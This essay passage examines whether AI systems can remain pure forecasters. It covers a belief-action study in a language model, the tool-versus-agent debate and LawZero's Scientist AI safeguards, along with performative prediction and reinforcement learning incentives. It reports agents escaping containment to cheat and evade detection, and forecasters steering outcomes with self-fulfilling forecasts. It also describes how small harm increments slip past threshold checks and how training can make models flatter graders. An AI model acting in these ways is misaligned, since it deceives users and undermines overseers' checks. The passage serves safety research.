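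The largest model came close to UCB's performance when it had to press every button once at the start, a rule that a few lines of scaffold code can enforce. Training also helped. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for untried buttons raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%, and a model trained to imitate 32,000 recorded runs of UCB did about as well as UCB itself. In this simple problem, the models predicted and chose tolerably well once they had the data, but without these fixes they tried too few buttons to collect it.

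These models were small and are now old. The best current models explore well in ARC-AGI-3. With its memory preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need to explore far more than people do, and says it was wrong. The failures of 2024 and 2025 no longer apply to language models in general, though many smaller ones still score below 6%.

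ARC-AGI-3 leaves out one of the hard parts, which is learning from random outcomes. Its games are deterministic, so pressing a key once shows what the key does in that situation. A model could play them very well and still abandon the better option in a bandit problem after a little bad luck, as the greedy agent did.

### From belief to action

Schmied and colleagues could compare what a model wrote with what it did. Okcu and colleagues tried to measure estimation and control separately inside one model, gpt-oss-20b, over 3,194 decisions in a small grid with a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's belief by training probes, small classifiers that read the agent's position, the key and the door from the network's internal activity. They estimated its preferences by looking for the values of neighbouring squares that best explained its moves.

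They then calculated the regret of each move, meaning how much value it gave up compared with the best move in each possible state, averaged over the belief. This splits exactly into two parts:

regret = (best move given the belief − move taken) + (best move if the state were known − best move given the belief)

Each term is an expected value. The first, which Okcu and colleagues call the belief-action gap, is a failure of control. The second is the value of perfect information, which comes from not knowing the state.

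Suppose a dam operator thinks there is a 60% chance of a heavy snowpack and a 40% chance of a light one. Opening the gate is worth 10 points if the snowpack is heavy and nothing if it is light. Shutting it is worth 10 points if the snowpack is light and nothing if it is heavy. Opening has an expected value of 6 points and shutting has 4, while an operator who knew the snowpack would always get 10. If the operator shuts the gate, the expected regret is 6 points, of which 2 come from ignoring their own belief and 4 from the uncertainty.

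Okcu and colleagues compared moves that they forced from the model before any reasoning with moves it made after reasoning:

| Quantity (average per decision) | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by 43% overall and by 37% on states the probes had not seen in training, while the belief the probes decoded became more diffuse. Taken at face value, reasoning improved control but worsened estimation, which would mean that the two can vary independently within one network.

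On new states, the share of positions the probes decoded exactly fell from 35% to 13%, but this does not necessarily mean the model had become less certain of its position. The whole grid is printed in the model's input at every step, so information about its position is always available. The probes read only the last three words or word fragments before the action, and the network may have stopped storing the position there by that point.

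The estimates of the model's preferences are even less reliable. The inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, when guessing at random among four moves would get 25%. If the values barely describe the model's preferences, its moves will seem to conflict with them even if its control is sound. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall in the gap could come from a better fit. The experiment used a single 9×9 layout with 142 possible states and no randomness, where an agent hardly needs an estimator.

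Okcu and colleagues also ran tests that don't rely on the inferred values. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. They also asked it factual questions about the grid along the way. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred move came with a change in whether any of six answers was correct. In three cases the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and still walked into it. Better knowledge of the grid explains few of the changes, as far as the questions could detect.

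The text of the reasoning had much more influence. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to it saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model gave its first choice a probability below 70%, the added sentence changed its preference every time. Even above 95%, it did so in 62.5% of cases, compared with about 10% for a neutral sentence. The model had the whole grid and could have checked the claim. As in self-delusion, it treated a statement in its own reasoning as evidence.

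Changing the network's internal activity worked far less well. A classifier could estimate fairly accurately from one set of activations how decided the model was. But pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. A probe can therefore find information in the network without finding what drives the choice. The same uncertainty applies to the belief-action gap, which treats the probes' output as the model's belief.

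## Can an AI be kept a pure forecaster?

In most language-model agents, one network produces both the beliefs and the choices, and researchers can't yet reliably tell the two apart. Some AI safety researchers would prefer to build AIs that only forecast. An agent that is good at bringing about outcomes has a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

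A forecaster with no preference between outcomes would not have that reason. If it could also guide research and check agents' proposed actions for danger, people could get much of the benefit of advanced AI with less of this risk. That depends on whether the forecaster would be useful enough to compete with agents and whether it would remain a forecaster.

### Tools and agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that we should expect general AI to be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but doesn't drive the car. In his definition, quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but the tool then explains the result to a user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always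 separate the calculation from this last step, and that a tool would have no reason to trick anyone.

Such a tool is much more than a forecaster, because it already contains a world model, a planner and an objective. It lacks only a way to carry out its plans, and its safety depends on the person who reads them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was criticizing, replied that such a tool would be hard to build and that it was not obvious people would or should develop general AI this way. Another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, pointed out that a tool's explanation might leave out the drawback that matters most to the user.

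In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly because people are slow. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, better software can at most double the system's speed. A firm that removes the person gains an advantage that its competitors can match only by doing the same.

Gwern also argues that agents will be better at forecasting itself, because they can choose what to observe and compute. Suppose a forecaster can take 100 readings to estimate the average levels of two rivers. Single readings typically vary by 10 centimetres on one river and 1 centimetre on the other. With 50 readings from each, the variances of the two estimates add up to 2.02, but taking 91 readings from the variable river and 9 from the steady one reduces the total to 1.21. Gwern makes the same point about choosing which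 parts of an input to process, how long to compute, which data to train on and which experiments to run. Since an agent can always choose not to act, it should in principle never do worse than a tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help.

This is a good argument about capability, but a forecaster can choose where to take readings without any preference about how high the rivers are. Cases where learning requires changing the system are harder, which is why dual control exists. A forecaster that can't experiment has to leave some questions open. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept this limitation in *The Scientist AI*. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, their system would average over both instead of seeking an experiment to decide between them.

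The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people will build agents, but expects large models trained to predict fixed data to supply most of the intelligence. He describes GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, as a predictor that took 99.9% of the training computation, plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot. Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so that figure is out of date. Even an up-to-date figure like this would be weak evidence of safety, because a very small addition can determine what a system aims at, as a single photograph does in V-JEPA 2-AC.

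Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author point out that a tool and a complete agent are not the only options. They divide agency into goals, awareness of the situation, planning and the ability to act, and give everyday examples in which different people supply them:

| Example | Goal | Awareness of the situation | Plan | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Client with a coach | client | client | coach | client |
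| Patient treated at home on a doctor's advice | patient | doctor | doctor | patient |
| Employer with a web designer | employer | both | mostly designer | designer |
| Executor of a will | the deceased | executor | executor | executor |

An AI could take any of these roles. Dividing the work may make each part easier to inspect, though the parts together still form an agent. Cotton-Barratt and a co-author warn that it may be hard to build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it aims of its own, much as a coach may have ulterior motives.

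### Deliberate and accidental conversion

People often confuse the claim that anyone who has a good forecaster can easily turn it into an agent with the claim that a forecaster will become an agent without anyone intending it.

There is plenty of evidence that deliberately turning a forecaster into an agent can take little effort, at least for some tasks. Sixty-two hours of robot data were enough for a video predictor to control an arm's reaching movements. Fornasiere and colleagues say that developers can easily give a language model goals through a scaffold, instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio said that anyone with an honest predictor can get a policy by asking how likely each action is to achieve a goal safely. At the dam, this would take one question for each gate setting. The resulting agent may still perform poorly, because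 finding good actions to ask about can require a long search even with perfect forecasts.

Developers can restrict what the public asks. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only factual questions and excluding those about what agents would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a drug. But whoever holds the model, whether its owner or a thief, can remove these restrictions. No training method can stop them from adding a planner later, so preventing deliberate conversion into an agent requires security measures and laws.

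The case for accidental conversion is more speculative. *Tools want to become agents* considers a tool that looks for the best plan to achieve a user's goal. Because the tool is one of the user's most powerful resources, the best plan for many goals may be to turn it into an agent that pursues the goal. A complicated plan might do this as a side effect that the user doesn't notice. This could happen with a planner that searches over unrestricted plans. Google Maps can't propose such a plan because it only plans routes, and a system that only gives probabilities doesn't propose plans.

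*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be one that pursues goals, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A reader objected that developers fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, so they aren't putting an agent in a box and asking it to make its predictions come true. That seems right about the training, but it doesn't settle what the training will produce. A good forecaster of chess games has to work out strong moves, so it may well contain something like a planner. But the forecaster uses that planner to predict the player's next move, and choosing forecasts for their effects would be a further step.

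*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* first proposed the non-agentic system called Scientist AI, and a comment on the paper suggests how that step might happen. A system that forms hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself, and wherever its world model is wrong, its outputs may look like those of a system with lasting goals. However, an ordinary error would rarely look like a goal for long, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many outputs that all favor the same result. The latest safety argument for Scientist AI rests largely on this observation.

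### Scientist AI

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. The system is built around a predictor that takes a statement and some context and gives the probability that the statement is true. Three safeguards are meant to keep it from becoming an agent.

The first changes the training data. A model trained to continue human text learns to imitate people who want things, so LawZero would first convert most text into records of who claimed what, and when. A web page that says the Earth is flat would become a true statement about what its writer claimed, and the predictor would have to infer separately whether the Earth is flat. Many such pages would mainly teach it about the people who write them.

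The second approach changes the training. The predictor learns to approximate what Bayes' rule implies, given a fixed set of records and some initial probabilities. Developers must not reward a version of the predictor, or choose it over another, because of what happens after it answers. They can record those events and use them as ordinary data in a later training run. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant.

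The third governs deployment. A scaffold of ordinary, inspectable code carries out any actions. Before releasing an answer, it queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. If these probabilities are 2% and 1%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by about 0.7, so a scaffold with a limit of 0.5 withholds it. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes the same kind of check for an agent's actions, such as installing a software patch, as part of a system that also includes independent verification.

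Small increases in the chance of harm can get past such a check. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the increases added up, the chance would go from 1% to over 99%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open how best to limit the total increase.

Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm despite the check:

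chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any one level of training error, before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the main question is whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a predictor that checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. The predictor might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 people for the chatbot to seriously harm them all. If it has a 1% chance of making each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of making all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

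They offer that figure only as an illustration, and it's probably far too optimistic, because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that can't recognize slow manipulation might approve all 10,000 messages, and the chance of this is the chance that it has that one flaw. Bengio and colleagues don't count harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation, though these would also harm the chatbot's users. They also say nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

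The argument for a small C is better. If training never uses the consequences of the predictor's answers, it does not directly favour predictors that coordinate their mistakes to cause harm. Such predictors could become more common only if this coordination happened to be correlated with features that training does favour.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system will have the same kinds of alignment failures as agents, and that the method will fall short for both theoretical and practical reasons. One theoretical gap is that a network might contain information it can't or doesn't express in its answers. Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved this. A practical gap is that they specify what the data conversion has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, LawZero has raised about $35 million, and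 a model competitive with the best current ones would cost billions.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. But LawZero is now working on such agents because, as Bengio told Wiblin, the world is demanding agents. This fits Gwern's argument that economic pressure favors agents over AIs that only inform people.

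### When a forecast is an action

Suppose a bank has a 90% chance of a run if a well-known forecaster publishes a probability above 50%, and a 10% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 10% would both be accurate, and both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy. When a forecast influences the outcome it predicts, researchers call it performative prediction. This also occurs when inflation forecasts affect prices, or when crime forecasts affect where the police go.

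Now suppose a forecast above 50% makes the chance of a run 95%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0475 for a forecast of 95% and 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. If developers train the forecaster on the results of its own published forecasts, training therefore favours the forecast that causes the run. More generally, the usual scoring rules give better expected scores when outcomes are easier to predict. This is the clearest way for a forecaster to become an agent when its developers intended only accuracy.

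A forecaster can even steer towards a target while making only accurate forecasts. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and its chance of moving right equals whatever chance the forecaster publishes, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Suppose the forecaster publishes 75% whenever the point is below 100 and 25% whenever it is above. The point then moves from 0 to 100 in about 200 steps, and every forecast is correct.

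Bengio and colleagues also define a symmetry condition that would rule out this predictor. Left and right are interchangeable in the example, so the forecasts have to be mirror images. If the predictor pushes the point right from 50, it must push it left just as strongly from −50, away from 100. However, the condition permits a predictor that always pushes the point back to 0. Training has to treat mirror-image predictors equally, but the finished predictor may still not be symmetrical.

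One older remedy is to withhold some forecasts at random and train only on those. Nobody reads them, so they can't affect the outcome. In the bank example, the chance of a run without a published forecast is 10%, so the forecaster learns to predict 10%, which stays accurate when published. But suppose officials reassure depositors whenever a published forecast exceeds 50%, and this cuts the chance of a run from 90% to 10%. The forecaster would predict 90%, and publishing that would make it wrong, although very useful as a warning. The method also wastes data, because developers who withhold one forecast in 100 can train on only 1% of the outcomes.

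Another scoring rule can remove the incentive by having two forecasters predict the same event and giving each its own score minus the other's. If both have the same information, causing a bank run improves both scores equally, so neither gains from it. This works less well if one knows more, because the better-informed forecaster might still gain by steering towards events where its advantage is larger.

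Scientist AI avoids the incentive by not training on the consequences of its forecasts, but someone still has to decide which forecast to publish. For each value that could be published, the scaffold queries the predictor for the probability of a run if that value were published, and looks for values that match the resulting probability. In the original example, both 90% and 10% match. In the example with the officials, no value matches, and the closest, 50%, is off by 40 percentage points. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such hypothetical questions accurately is still an open problem.

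If several values match, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a choice that ignores the consequences, such as the forecast that commits least about the future. This may not be safe. If the two accurate forecasts were 85% and 10%, the less committal one would be 85%, and publishing it would probably cause a run. Bengio and colleagues instead let the scaffold choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which here is 10%. That is sensible, but the scaffold is then choosing a forecast for its effect on the bank, as an agent would. The advantage of their design is that people can inspect the objective in the code.

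### What reinforcement learning changes

If an engineer freezes a forecaster and adds a planner, as in V-JEPA 2-AC, the forecaster's predictions stay the same. But reinforcement learning changes the forecaster's own weights. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please people amounts to training it to choose outputs for their consequences, which leads to problems such as flattery.

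Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback favours answers that steer people over answers that are simply honest, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who judge them. To test this, researchers could take versions of a model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, teach each version that its grader wants one thing and its users want another, and check whether its answers follow the grader's wishes or the users'.

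If later versions sided more with the grader, the extra reinforcement learning would be the obvious explanation. The result would be evidence about what the models tend to do, not how accurately they forecast. A model could keep all its knowledge of the weather and still become more likely to say what its grader rewards.

That would matter most if a company used the same model to forecast the dangers of its own plans. Rewarding the model only for accurate forecasts would help, since the truth would then score best, but the bank example shows that this can fail when forecasts affect events. A company could instead keep a frozen copy of the forecaster from before reinforcement learning and use it to check the agent. The copy wouldn't pick up the agent's new dispositions, but it would also lack what the agent had since learned by acting. And if it was an ordinary language model, it would still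 forecast what people would write about the danger, which may differ from how dangerous the plan is.
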